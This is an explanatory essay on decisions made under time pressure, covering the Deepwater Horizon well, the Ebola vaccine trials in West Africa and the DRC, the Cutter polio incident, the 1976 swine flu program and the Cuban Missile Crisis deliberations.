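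Hsieh (2011), in *Application of MODFLOW for oil reservoir simulation during the Deepwater Horizon Crisis*, claims only that a well without a leak was a reasonable explanation for the pressure readings. He had adjusted the model to fit the data, so the match could not rule out a leak. During the second day, the model predicted a larger rise in pressure than the gauges measured, and the fear of a leak returned. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters* (2013), Peter Flemings, a geologist on the team, concluded from BP's data that the reservoir was long and narrow. The model matched the readings again once it used that shape.

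A model that needs a new shape after two days is weak evidence by itself. But ships also surveyed the rock with sound waves up to four times a day, and could have detected a pocket of oil as small as 6,000 to 14,000 barrels. They had found nothing by the 11th day, so any leak at the most likely point of escape was smaller than about 1,300 barrels a day. Sonar surveys also found no oil or gas breaking through the seabed.

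On 3 August BP began pumping mud into the well again, an operation called a static kill. The oil was no longer moving, so BP could pump slowly, and the pressure at the wellhead rose by only about 35 psi in the first test. BP pumped in cement within two days. The relief well, which experts had trusted from the start, reached Macondo in mid-September, about two months after the oil stopped.

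## The Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea and the trials that came too late

Unlike BP's engineers, who could tell they had succeeded when the oil stopped, researchers testing vaccines in the West African Ebola epidemic could find out whether a vaccine worked only while people were still catching the disease. Three large trials began there between February and April 2015, when the epidemic was already fading, and only the Guinea trial could estimate how well a vaccine protected people.

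Ebola causes fever, vomiting and sometimes bleeding, and kills between 25% and 90% of the people it infects, depending on the outbreak. This epidemic began with one child in Guinea in December 2013. The US National Academies' *Integrating Clinical Research into Epidemic Response* (2017), a review of the research done during the epidemic, gives a final toll of 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Nobody could infect volunteers with such a deadly virus, and earlier outbreaks had been too small and brief for a trial, so a large natural outbreak was the only chance to test whether a vaccine protected people.

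### How a ring trial works

Ring vaccination means vaccinating the people around each new case, to surround the infection with people who are immune. Health workers used it to eradicate smallpox in the 1970s. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015) describes how the team in Guinea turned it into an experiment:

1. After a laboratory confirmed a new case, a team visited the patient's community and asked permission to work there.
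2. The team listed the patient's contacts, such as people who shared the household or had touched the patient's body or bedding. It also listed the contacts of those contacts, mostly neighbors and extended family. A typical ring had about 80 people.
3. Once the list was closed, the team telephoned for a random assignment. Either every eligible adult in the ring could have the vaccine immediately, or they would all wait 21 days.
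4. The researchers compared how many people in each group fell ill from the tenth day after the assignment.

They ignored earlier cases because Ebola takes about ten days to produce symptoms and the vaccine needs time to work. By the time the team assigned a ring to a group, its first patient had been ill for about ten days on average, so some close contacts were already infected. The vaccine had a better chance of protecting the contacts of contacts, who made up more than 80% of the people listed.

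The waiting group was a compromise. At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in September 2014, a researcher from the drug company GSK proposed giving half the volunteers an existing vaccine against another disease. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran much of the frontline care, thought it indefensible to withhold the Ebola vaccine from people at risk. With a 21-day wait, the researchers had a comparison group and could still offer everyone the vaccine. They chose 21 days because 95% of Ebola cases appear within that time after infection.

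This design suits a shrinking epidemic because it enrolls people around each new case. In Guinea's delayed rings, about 0.5% of eligible people fell ill during the three weeks in which the trial counted cases, compared with about 0.13% of the three countries' population over the whole epidemic. The trial in Liberia planned to enroll 28,000 people from the general population and give a third of them a placebo. At the average rate for the whole epidemic, that placebo group would have had about 12 cases, and most of the epidemic was over before the trial began. Covid-19 trials did not have this problem because infections were common.

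The trial randomized whole rings, and people in a ring share an exposure, so six cases in one ring are much weaker evidence than six cases in six rings. The researchers calculated that they would need about 190 rings if the vaccine's true efficacy was 70%, or 98 if it was 90%.

The trial's designers had also chosen rings partly out of necessity. When US agencies presented their plans for Liberia and Sierra Leone in October 2014, nobody had planned a trial for Guinea. The group that formed to design one concluded that the country lacked the capacity for a large trial in the general population.

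### Sixteen cases and none

The vaccine, rVSV-ZEBOV, is a live animal virus altered to carry an Ebola surface protein. Random assignment began on 1 April 2015. *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine expressing Ebola surface glycoprotein* (Henao-Restrepo, Longini and colleagues, 2015) reported the interim results at the end of July, and *Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reported the final results.

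| | Interim | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Rings assigned to immediate / delayed vaccination | 48 / 42 | 51 / 47 |
| People in those rings | 7,651 | 9,096 |
| Cases from day 10 among people vaccinated immediately | 0 of 2,014 | 0 of 2,108 |
| Cases from day 10 among eligible people in delayed rings | 16 of 2,380 | 16 of 3,075 |
| Estimated efficacy (95% interval) | 100% (74.7 to 100) | 100% (68.9 to 100) |

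The 16 cases came from only seven rings. If the vaccine did nothing, each affected ring could have been in either group. The chance that all seven would be among the 42 delayed rings out of 90 is

(42/90) × (41/89) × (40/88) × (39/87) × (38/86) × (37/85) × (36/84) ≈ 0.0036,

or about 1 in 280. That would normally count as strong evidence. But researchers who look at their data before the end of a trial give themselves an extra chance to be fooled, so they set a stricter standard for stopping early. In this trial the probability had to be below 0.0027, and the result narrowly missed. By the same arithmetic, one more affected ring in the delayed group would have been enough.

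The independent board monitoring the trial knew this and still advised the researchers to stop randomizing. No vaccinated person had fallen ill from day 10 onward, and Guinea had so few new cases that the trial was unlikely to gain many more rings. From the end of July, the team vaccinated every new ring immediately and soon included children from the age of six. By 19 July, WHO had counted 27,705 cases across the three countries, about 97% of the eventual total.

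### How strong was the evidence?

The National Academies' reviewers were much less confident in the vaccine than headlines about 100% protection suggested. They objected that the main comparison included only people who had taken the vaccine in the immediate rings, about two-thirds of those eligible, but everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who would later refuse it.

The usual method, intention to treat, keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the vaccine. Counted this way, there were seven cases among eligible people in the immediate rings and 16 in the delayed ones, and the estimated protection falls to 65%, with an interval from −47% to 91%. None of the seven had been vaccinated, but the reviewers pointed out that people who accepted the vaccine may have been less exposed to the virus to begin with. They thought the vaccine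 most likely gave some protection, possibly a lot, but that its efficacy could be "quite low or even zero".

Henao-Restrepo and colleagues had argued in 2015 that such a bias was unlikely, because the two groups had similar rates of Ebola in the first ten days. But the same paper contains some evidence for the critics. Within the immediate rings, nine of the 2,014 vaccinated people fell ill in those first days, and so did nine of the 1,021 eligible people who went unvaccinated. The vaccinated people therefore had about half the rate of illness before the vaccine could have had much effect. Some of the unvaccinated people may have missed the vaccination visit because they were already getting sick.

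A twofold difference in exposure would not explain the result. About 14 of the vaccinated people would have fallen ill from day 10 onward at the rate in the delayed rings, and about seven at half that rate, but none did. Chance is harder to rule out, because seven cases could easily come from just three rings.

Two other results favor the vaccine. When the researchers compared only people who had consented on the first day, they found ten cases in the delayed rings and none among those vaccinated immediately. None of the 5,837 people vaccinated in the whole trial developed Ebola ten or more days after the injection, though those who joined last faced less risk because the epidemic was ending.

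These results make it very likely that the vaccine worked but leave its exact efficacy uncertain. Phil Krause, a consultant whose talk appears in *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure*, reaches a similar conclusion and notes that a large observational study in the Democratic Republic of the Congo later added to the evidence. However, Krause overstates the evidence by listing the intention-to-treat analysis among those that consistently showed substantial protection, since its confidence interval included zero.

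The reviewers also thought the team should have kept randomizing. That would probably have helped only a little, because the team formed just 16 more rings after it stopped randomizing. If half of those rings had waited for the vaccine and been affected as often as the earlier delayed rings, the trial would have gained about one more affected ring. But several hundred people would have waited three weeks for a vaccine that had so far protected everyone who took it in time.

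The result also made a better trial harder to run later, because the reviewers expected people to consider it unethical to withhold the vaccine in another outbreak. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* describes how health workers used ring vaccination again to contain Ebola when it reappeared in Guinea in March 2016.

### Liberia and Sierra Leone

| Trial | First enrollment | State of the epidemic | People enrolled | Efficacy |
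|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVAIL, Liberia | 2 February 2015 | No cases for two weeks in March | 1,500 | Not measured |
| Ring trial, Guinea | 23 March 2015 (pilot) | 476 more cases by January 2016 | 9,096 in randomized rings | 100% (68.9 to 100) |
| STRIVE, Sierra Leone | 9 April 2015 | Cases already falling | 8,673 | Not measured |
| EBOVAC-Salone, Sierra Leone | 8 October 2015 | Almost over | About 40 in its first stage | Not measured |

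The Liberian trial had the most rigorous design. The US National Institutes of Health and the Liberian health ministry compared two vaccines with a saltwater placebo, and neither volunteers nor staff knew who had received which. The researchers meant to move straight from a small safety stage to the full 28,000 people. In March the trial's monitors recommended doing so, but by then Liberia had gone two weeks without a case. The researchers enrolled 1,500 people and gave up on measuring efficacy. According to the National Academies, the full trial could have gone ahead if it had begun a few months earlier.

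In Sierra Leone, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and local partners enrolled health workers and others on the front line, who were at higher risk than the general public. They first planned to introduce the vaccine at one site after another in random order. This proved too complicated, so they randomized individuals to get it immediately or 18 to 24 weeks later. No participants caught Ebola during the trial.

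Both trials used the same vaccine as the one in Guinea, and Sierra Leone's began enrolling within days of Guinea's. The ring design gave Guinea's trial a large advantage, but Guinea also still had cases. A ring trial that started in Liberia in mid-March would have had very few new patients to form rings around.

The trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone still produced useful information. The team in Guinea had decided not to take blood samples, so it could not measure people's immune responses. In Liberia, 79% of people who had received rVSV-ZEBOV still had an antibody response after a year, compared with 7% of those given salt water. Sierra Leone's trial produced the largest collection of safety data on the vaccine.

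### What could have been ready

Canada's public health agency had developed the vaccine, and researchers had shown about a decade before the epidemic that it protected monkeys. A single dose given at least a week before exposure protected them completely. But the first trials in people began only in October 2014, ten months after the epidemic started. A vaccine for rare outbreaks in poor countries offered little profit, and nobody had paid to take it further. The chair of Gavi, which buys vaccines for such countries, later called this a "market failure". Wellcome's *Ebola vaccine shows promising results* reports that a small company, NewLink Genetics, held the license and that the large manufacturer Merck became involved only in November 2014.

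The early human trials went quickly once people wanted them. British regulators approved one Ebola vaccine trial in four working days, and researchers started eight trials of rVSV-ZEBOV between September and December. These eight tested safety and dose in healthy volunteers in places such as Switzerland, Germany and Kenya. Researchers could have run them in any year since the monkey studies. Because they had not, manufacturers still did not know what dose to use when the epidemic was at its worst, which helped delay the efficacy trials until 2015.

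Preparation was also lacking in Guinea itself. Of the 476 cases there during the trial, 281 neither started a ring nor occurred in one. Most of these came in March and April, while many of the teams were still in training. The trial formed 117 of its planned 190 rings, and it might have formed them all if trained teams had been in place from the start.

Trials of treatments did worse, and the National Academies found that none of them established conclusively whether a drug worked. Researchers had divided their efforts and disagreed about whether randomizing dying patients was ethical. The National Academies thought it was ethical, because nobody knew whether the drugs would help or harm.

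Some evidence can be gathered only during a crisis, so researchers should not use that time for anything they could settle beforehand. The National Academies recommended taking promising vaccines and drugs through early human trials between epidemics. They also wanted researchers to agree on template trial designs with ethics boards and local communities in advance, and to prepare contracts for sharing data and samples.

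### The outbreak of 2026

Officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus in West Africa, on 15 May 2026. No approved vaccine existed for it. Researchers gave the first injection on 26 October, in a ring trial that can test several vaccines together, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). This was a little over five months after the declaration, whereas the trial in Guinea began about a year after the outbreak was identified. Researchers moved faster partly because the first candidate was the Guinea vaccine, now licensed as Ervebo. But the DRC had confirmed more than 9,500 cases by then.

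The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo entered the trial on 30 November. Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports over 12,100 confirmed cases by then. Steve Ahuka-Mundeke, who manages the national response, said that for years there had been a vaccine for the West African virus "but nothing for Bundibugyo". Researchers have plenty of cases this time, but they may struggle to find the right people to vaccinate. ABC News' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that new cases are still appearing among people nobody was monitoring as contacts, and a ring trial cannot enroll contacts nobody has identified.

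## Two emergency vaccination programs that did harm

The Ebola vaccine came too late for most of the people in West Africa who needed it. In 1955 and again in 1976, US officials quickly got new vaccines to millions of people, and the vaccines paralyzed or killed some of them. Some batches of the 1955 polio vaccine contained live virus. The 1976 swine flu vaccine was much safer, but officials gave it to more than 40 million people to protect them from a pandemic that never came.

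### How live virus survived in the polio vaccine

Researchers learned to grow poliovirus in laboratory cultures in 1949. Jonas Salk then developed a vaccine in about six years. *Antiviral Inactivated Vaccines* describes this as faster than usual. To make the vaccine, manufacturers grew large amounts of dangerous virus and killed it with formaldehyde. Formaldehyde bonds to the virus's protein shell and genetic material, so the virus can no longer multiply. With the right treatment, the shell keeps enough of its shape for the immune system to learn to recognize the virus.

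Salk expected formaldehyde to kill the same fraction of the remaining virus each day, so the amount of live virus would fall in a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Technicians could measure only the first few days of the decline, because after that a sample held too few live particles to detect. They extended the line to decide how long the treatment should last.

Suppose, for illustration, that each milliliter starts with 10 million live particles and that formaldehyde kills 90% of those remaining every 12 hours. After three days, ten are left per milliliter. After nine days, the straight line predicts one live particle in 100 million liters, which seems very safe.

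If one particle in 10 million were inside a clump of virus and debris from the monkey cells in which it grew, where formaldehyde took ten times as long to work, the count on day three would hardly change. But after nine days, one live particle would remain in about every 63 milliliters, or roughly one dose in 60. Manufacturers filtered out debris before adding formaldehyde, but some filters let material through, and new clumps could form while the fluid was in storage.

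A final safety test could easily miss contamination at this level. If a laboratory tested 60 milliliters of the imaginary vaccine, the chance of finding no live virus would be

e^(−60/63) ≈ 39%.

*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of a book on the disaster, says the manufacturers did not fully understand the inactivation procedure. All five companies making the vaccine had trouble killing all of the virus.

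### From the announcement to the withdrawal

On 12 April 1955, researchers at the University of Michigan announced that a large field trial had shown the polio vaccine to be safe and effective. The US government licensed it within hours, according to *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of how Britain promoted polio vaccination. Manufacturers had already built up stocks, as Covid-19 vaccine makers later did, so they could ship it immediately.

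The trial was good evidence that Salk's vaccine worked, but much weaker evidence that the new batches were safe. Three laboratories had tested every batch used in the trial, and each manufacturer had to produce 11 good batches in a row. The licensing rules dropped both requirements. A company could now discard a batch that contained live virus and sell the next one, even though the failure suggested a problem in its process.

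Bernice Eddy, who tested vaccines at the government's Laboratory of Biologics Control, had also given a direct warning. In 1954 she found that some monkeys injected with the vaccine had become paralyzed, and she reported this to her superiors and gave them photographs. William Sebrell, the director of the National Institutes of Health, which included the laboratory, rejected her report. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes another warning, from the Swedish virologist Sven Gard, and political pressure to issue the licenses quickly. Gard did not object to killed vaccines in general, and he worked on one that Sweden introduced for infants in 1957.

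Within two weeks of the release, vaccinated children in California and Idaho were developing paralysis and spreading the virus to others (Offit 2005, *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*). Most of the harm came from vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in Berkeley, which withdrew it on 27 April, 15 days after the announcement.

Counts of the victims differ, partly because they measure different things. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that 120,000 children received vaccine containing live virus, 70,000 got mild polio, 200 were permanently disabled and ten died. *Past and Present Vaccinations in Sweden* gives 40,000 cases of polio, 200 people paralyzed and ten deaths. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines to lower costs* gives 220,000 infections, 164 people paralyzed and ten deaths. Its infection count is higher than the number of children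 who received live virus, so it presumably includes people who caught the virus from them. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, so far fewer fell ill than were infected.

The vaccine paralyzed 56 of the children who received it, and the virus they passed on paralyzed another 113 people, so about two-thirds of the people paralyzed had not taken the vaccine. Five people died in each group.

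### Who was to blame, and what changed

Government inspectors examined Cutter's factory and records and found nothing wrong with its production methods. A congressional hearing mainly blamed the government laboratory for checking the vaccine too little. *Epidemiological indicators* also links 37 cases to vaccine made by another company, Wyeth. So a careful company could probably have followed the official process and still sold vaccine containing live virus.

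The first lawsuit against Cutter went to trial in Oakland in November 1957 (Offit, 2006, *Legacy of an ill-fated vaccine*). The jury decided that the company had not been negligent but still had to pay, because selling a vaccine implied a promise that it was safe. The verdict worried other manufacturers, who could now be liable for injuries even if they had not been negligent.

Regulators required a second filtration during the formaldehyde treatment, larger test samples and proof that a factory could consistently produce good batches. The government replaced the small Laboratory of Biologics Control with a larger division, and the Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC) set up a national system for tracking polio cases. *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* credits the incident with strengthening the rules for developing and releasing vaccines in general. Vaccination resumed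 after a short pause, and polio declined sharply.

### The swine flu decision of March 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One recruit refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the CDC found that he and three others had swine flu. Experts thought a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to this type of virus.

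Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what followed at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. They count 13 sick soldiers, including the one who died, and up to 500 infected. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, by the then head of the government's infectious disease institute, estimates about 200 infections and describes the illness as mostly mild. By early March, nobody had found the virus spreading among people anywhere else.

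The CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't compare their estimates. Russell Alexander, a public health researcher from Seattle, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. A reporter who was there remembered that nobody answered.

Only production had a real deadline. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished making the year's supply. They would soon slaughter the roosters, as they did every year, and after that they could not have restarted for several months. In a memo, the CDC's director, David Sencer, applied this deadline to the whole program. He warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and asked the government to decide within two weeks to make the vaccine and give it to 213 million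 people.

The warnings became more alarming as they moved up the government. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him the probability was unknown. Mathews then wrote to the White House budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Gerald Ford's aides worried that the memo would leak if he rejected it, and one recalled thinking, "That memo's a gun to our head." Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, remembered the reasoning as "So why decide twice? Commit now and be done with it."

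Ford consulted a group of scientists on 24 March, but Alexander was not invited. Ford asked whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke, though one of the scientists later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait for a proven threat. Ford announced the same day that he wanted enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### Insurers delay the program

By June, trials had shown that one dose would not work well for children, because one type of vaccine caused too many reactions and the other gave too little protection. Albert Sabin, the inventor of a rival polio vaccine, had supported the program in March but now wanted to keep the vaccine ready and wait for another outbreak. Sencer replied that a pandemic strain could be widespread in under two months, while most vaccination programs would need two or three months to finish, and the shots took another two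 weeks to work. Most of the advisers agreed with Sencer.

Then the insurance companies refused to cover the manufacturers. In 1974 a court had upheld a ruling that Wyeth pay $200,000 to an infant who had developed polio after vaccination. The insurers worried about such awards, but they worried more about the cost of defending the manufacturers against huge numbers of baseless claims. Government lawyers had spent the spring negotiating with the manufacturers without speaking to the insurers. The manufacturers kept making vaccine but refused to bottle it, and by late July they had about 100 million doses in bulk.

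An unrelated outbreak ended the deadlock. In early August, people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia began dying of an unidentified lung disease, and for a few days officials suspected swine flu. Tests soon ruled it out, but Congress was already alarmed. On 12 August Ford signed a law that directed injured people to sue the federal government instead of the manufacturers. Vaccination could begin on 1 October, about three months later than planned.

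| Date in 1976 | Human-to-human swine flu found since Fort Dix | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | None | Make the vaccine and give it to everyone |
| 22 June | None | Continue, with children waiting for another trial |
| 19 July | None | Ford seeks help from Congress on liability |
| 12 August | None | Ford signs the liability law |
| 1 October | None | Vaccination begins |
| 16 December | One possible case, in Missouri | Vaccination stops |

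When Ford reviewed the program in July, he asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official running it, whether their assumptions about the disease had changed. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. But most specialists had become less worried with every week that passed without a case. Ford had received no estimate of the probability in March, so he could not see that it had fallen.

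### The Guillain-Barré cases

On 11 October, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh shortly after getting their shots at the same clinic. Nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Officials knew that some people that age would die on any given day, but they had not prepared the states or the press for such coincidences. More than 40 million people still got the vaccine in 11 weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season.

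In late November, a Minnesota doctor reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's program, called the CDC, which showed little interest in one case. He searched the medical literature and found reports of earlier cases after flu vaccination. "We felt we were sitting on a bomb," he later said. Within about a week, he had heard of three more cases, and others turned up in Alabama and New Jersey.

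The CDC surveyed neurologists in 11 states. By January it estimated that vaccinated people had 11 times the usual risk, or about one case per 105,000. That is about 0.9 extra cases per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean roughly 350 extra cases among 40 million people. The estimated death rate of one in 2 million would mean about 20 deaths. For comparison, Cutter's contaminated vaccine paralyzed about 47 of every 100,000 children who received it. The swine flu trials included only thousands of volunteers, far too few to reveal such a rare reaction.

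Ford agreed to suspend the program on 16 December, before anyone was sure that the vaccine was responsible. The consent forms did not mention the risk, and officials could not add it until they knew how large it was. If swine flu had been spreading, few people would have considered stopping. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar, who managed the program at the CDC, call the surveillance system the program's "Trojan horse". They had built it to detect side effects, and it detected one serious enough to end the program.

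### Making the vaccine and giving it

Neustadt and Fineberg think the program's central mistake was to combine the decision to order vaccine with the decision to inject it. Officials had to order vaccine in March to have any by autumn, but they could have waited for evidence that the virus was spreading before deciding to use it. By combining the decisions, Sencer gave everyone above him two weeks to judge a mass vaccination plan that they could have studied for months.

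They also thought officials should have answered Alexander's question before starting the program, and they expanded it to "What evidence on which things, when and why, would make us change the course". For example, Sencer might have ordered the vaccine and arranged for vaccination to start automatically after a second outbreak of a certain size. This would also have addressed his worry that a White House in an election year might hesitate. In 1977, Congress's auditors similarly recommended that officials acting on little evidence set dates in advance for formally reviewing a program.

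Scheduling a review is not enough, because Ford reviewed the program in July and learned nothing. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to write down their assumptions beforehand, including how likely a pandemic was, how severe it might be, how many doses each person needed and whether manufacturers could get insurance. If experts put numbers on their judgments, they would have to explain why they disagreed, and a later review could check whether the numbers had changed. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give such numbers, which they considered unscientific.

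They also argued that several people involved had causes of their own that the program would advance, such as raising public support for preventive medicine, and that experts were overconfident in theories based on only three well-observed pandemics. In their view, Sencer also risked the CDC's reputation on a disaster that almost everyone he consulted thought unlikely, without considering what would happen if it didn't occur.

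### Was the choice reasonable at the time?

Sencer and Millar defend the decision by arguing that it is better to do too much than too little when lives are at stake. They call the $137 million cost small compared with the cost of a pandemic. They feared that if they waited for more outbreaks, the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. In 1918, several months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp and the widespread epidemics, so a spring without more outbreaks was not very reassuring.

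A rough calculation favors vaccinating over doing nothing. The 1957 flu pandemic, which wasn't unusually severe, killed more than 60,000 Americans, or about 35 per 100,000. The swine flu vaccine killed perhaps 0.05 per 100,000. If the vaccine worked well, giving it to everyone would have saved lives on average as long as the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1957 was more than about one in 700. The advisers' private estimates in March were well above that. By October the chance was surely much lower, though nobody had estimated it.

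But Alexander and Sabin still wanted the vaccine ready for use, so the choice depended on how quickly the country could respond to a new outbreak. The campaign's pace gives Sencer some support. In its best week, states vaccinated 6.4 million people, and at that rate the 146 million doses on order would have taken 23 weeks to give. But people would have been much more eager if their neighbors were dying, and some state officials insisted that they could have finished in six to eight weeks. Neustadt and Fineberg also point out that the CDC's study of stockpiling assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays. Britain kept a small stockpile and a program for high-risk groups, but no pandemic came, so nobody learned whether that would have been enough.

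Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to start injections because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone is open to serious debate. They are less convincing about their own role in the alarm. They say the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second fact in Sencer's memo was that a related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

### Different errors and different repairs

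Another few weeks of testing in 1955 might have exposed the live virus before it reached any children. In 1976 the insurers forced a delay of about three months that made almost no difference to the decision. By October the Southern Hemisphere had gone through its winter flu season without an outbreak, but nobody had agreed in March that this would count as a reason to hold back. Ordering the vaccine was sensible, but it was a mistake to keep to the rest of the plan as the reasons for it weakened.

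Cutter's failure showed the need for better checks on the product, and the Covid-19 program kept such checks even as it overlapped most other stages of development. The problems of 1976 were mostly in how officials made decisions, and they were less completely fixed. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, public health officials had mostly waited for a new flu virus to appear before planning a response, but after 1976 they began planning ahead. Under a later draft plan, officials were to be as clear about what they did not know as about what they did.

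Two weeks after taking office in 1977, Califano had to decide whether to release some of the suspended swine flu vaccine. An ordinary strain of flu had broken out in a Miami nursing home, and the only vaccine against it was mixed with the swine flu vaccine. He brought in experts from outside the usual circle, let them argue in front of the public and television cameras, and released the mixed vaccine only for people at high risk. When his advisers met about another new strain in January 1978, they had a list of specific questions to answer, but Neustadt and Fineberg report that nobody made them go through it one question at a time.

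## The Cuban Missile Crisis and decisions made in days

In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had days to decide what to do about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of the 16th and called in his main advisers before noon. The group, which became known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), deliberated in secret until Kennedy told the public on the 22nd. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on the 28th, the 13th day of the crisis.

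Kennedy taped many of the meetings, so historians can compare what people said on the first day with what they said on the third. Welch and Blight note in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the recordings are unusually candid because nobody else knew about them, except possibly Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general. Some passages are hard to hear, and the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that every transcript is an imperfect version of the conversation.

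### The first day's answer

On the first morning Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described two broad courses. The US could bomb the missile sites without warning, or it could alert its allies and put growing pressure on Khrushchev and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro. The advisers talked mostly about bombing. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire. He also wanted it to hit Cuba's airfields, and he thought such a strike might kill two or three thousand Cubans. The advisers discussed a naval blockade mainly as an addition to the bombing.

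Near the end, according to the transcript from the John F. Kennedy Library, the president said, "We're certainly going to do number one." He meant an attack on the missile sites, and he left open whether to add a wider air strike or an invasion. General Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), recorded the same certainty in his *Memorandum for the record, October 16*.

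If Kennedy had been forced to choose that day, he would probably have chosen an air strike. But the earliest date McNamara gave for a properly prepared strike was Saturday the 20th, because the pilots needed new photographs of their targets. So even a decision on the first day would have left time to reconsider, but somebody would have had to reopen the question. Officials failed to do that effectively with the swine flu program in 1976.

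McNamara began to reopen the question that evening. In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, he complained that nobody had properly considered the consequences. He asked "what kind of a world do we live in" if the US went ahead with the first 50 to 100 bombing flights. After Kennedy left, he described a middle course. The US would watch the missiles constantly, search ships for more offensive weapons, and threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack if anyone prepared to launch the missiles. He admitted that this didn't seem very acceptable, but told his colleagues to "wait until you work on the others."

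### What two more days changed

New photographs at first made the advisers more aggressive. By 18 October analysts had found sites for longer-range missiles that could threaten most of the continental US, along with crates that seemed to hold bombers. The smallest strike plan had called for about 50 flights, but with more targets, a strike now seemed to need 200 or more. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reports that McNamara told the group that morning to consider nothing less than a full invasion.

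The group then discussed what Khrushchev would do next. McNamara estimated that an air strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens and expected a strong response. Others feared that Khrushchev would seize West Berlin, which the US could not hold without risking nuclear war. George Ball, Rusk's deputy, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, preferred a blockade. He thought the Soviets would probably respect one that had a legal basis, and he wanted to make it easy for Khrushchev to back down.

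Kennedy was still sketching a timetable for an air strike during that meeting, with an announcement on Friday and the bombing on Saturday. Near midnight he dictated a note saying that opinions "had obviously switched" to a blockade. He wanted a limited blockade, aimed at offensive weapons, without a declaration of war. The US could tighten it later. A State Department lawyer had suggested calling it a "defensive quarantine".

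The quarantine's main advantage was that it left the other options open. Kennedy could still bomb the missiles later, but if he bombed first he could not go back to a quarantine. When he met the Joint Chiefs the next morning, they still wanted a massive surprise attack. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, said a blockade would lead to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich".

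LeMay argued that if the US waited, the Soviets would hide the missiles in the woods and get them ready to fire. Analysts had just judged two sites operational, so he was right about the second danger, and McNamara's original condition for bombing no longer held. But Naftali and Zelikow explain that the missiles and their equipment were far too large to hide in the woods, which American officials understood only some days later. A decision on the first day would have relied partly on this mistake, because the fear that the Soviets would hide the missiles was a main argument for attacking without warning.

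### The quarantine and the secret trade

The quarantine took effect on 24 October, two days after Kennedy announced it. An intelligence note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* reports that Soviet ships turned away from Cuba that day and the next. The US let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* continue after it identified its cargo. Kennedy also let an East German ship through. In *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, he reasons that he will soon know more about Khrushchev's response and can still stop another ship, the *Grozny*.

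Meanwhile, the military prepared to attack. On 21 October the general in charge of the air strike asked for 150 more planes to hit the missiles, or 500 for "the whole job", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Kennedy said that if he ordered a strike, it would be the larger one.

According to *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, Khrushchev vaguely proposed in a private letter on 26 October to withdraw the missiles if the US promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he also demanded that the US remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, writes in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* that almost all of Kennedy's advisers wanted him to refuse this trade. Kennedy secretly accepted it. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening,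 and the US was to remove the Jupiters within a few months. In public, the US promised only not to invade Cuba.

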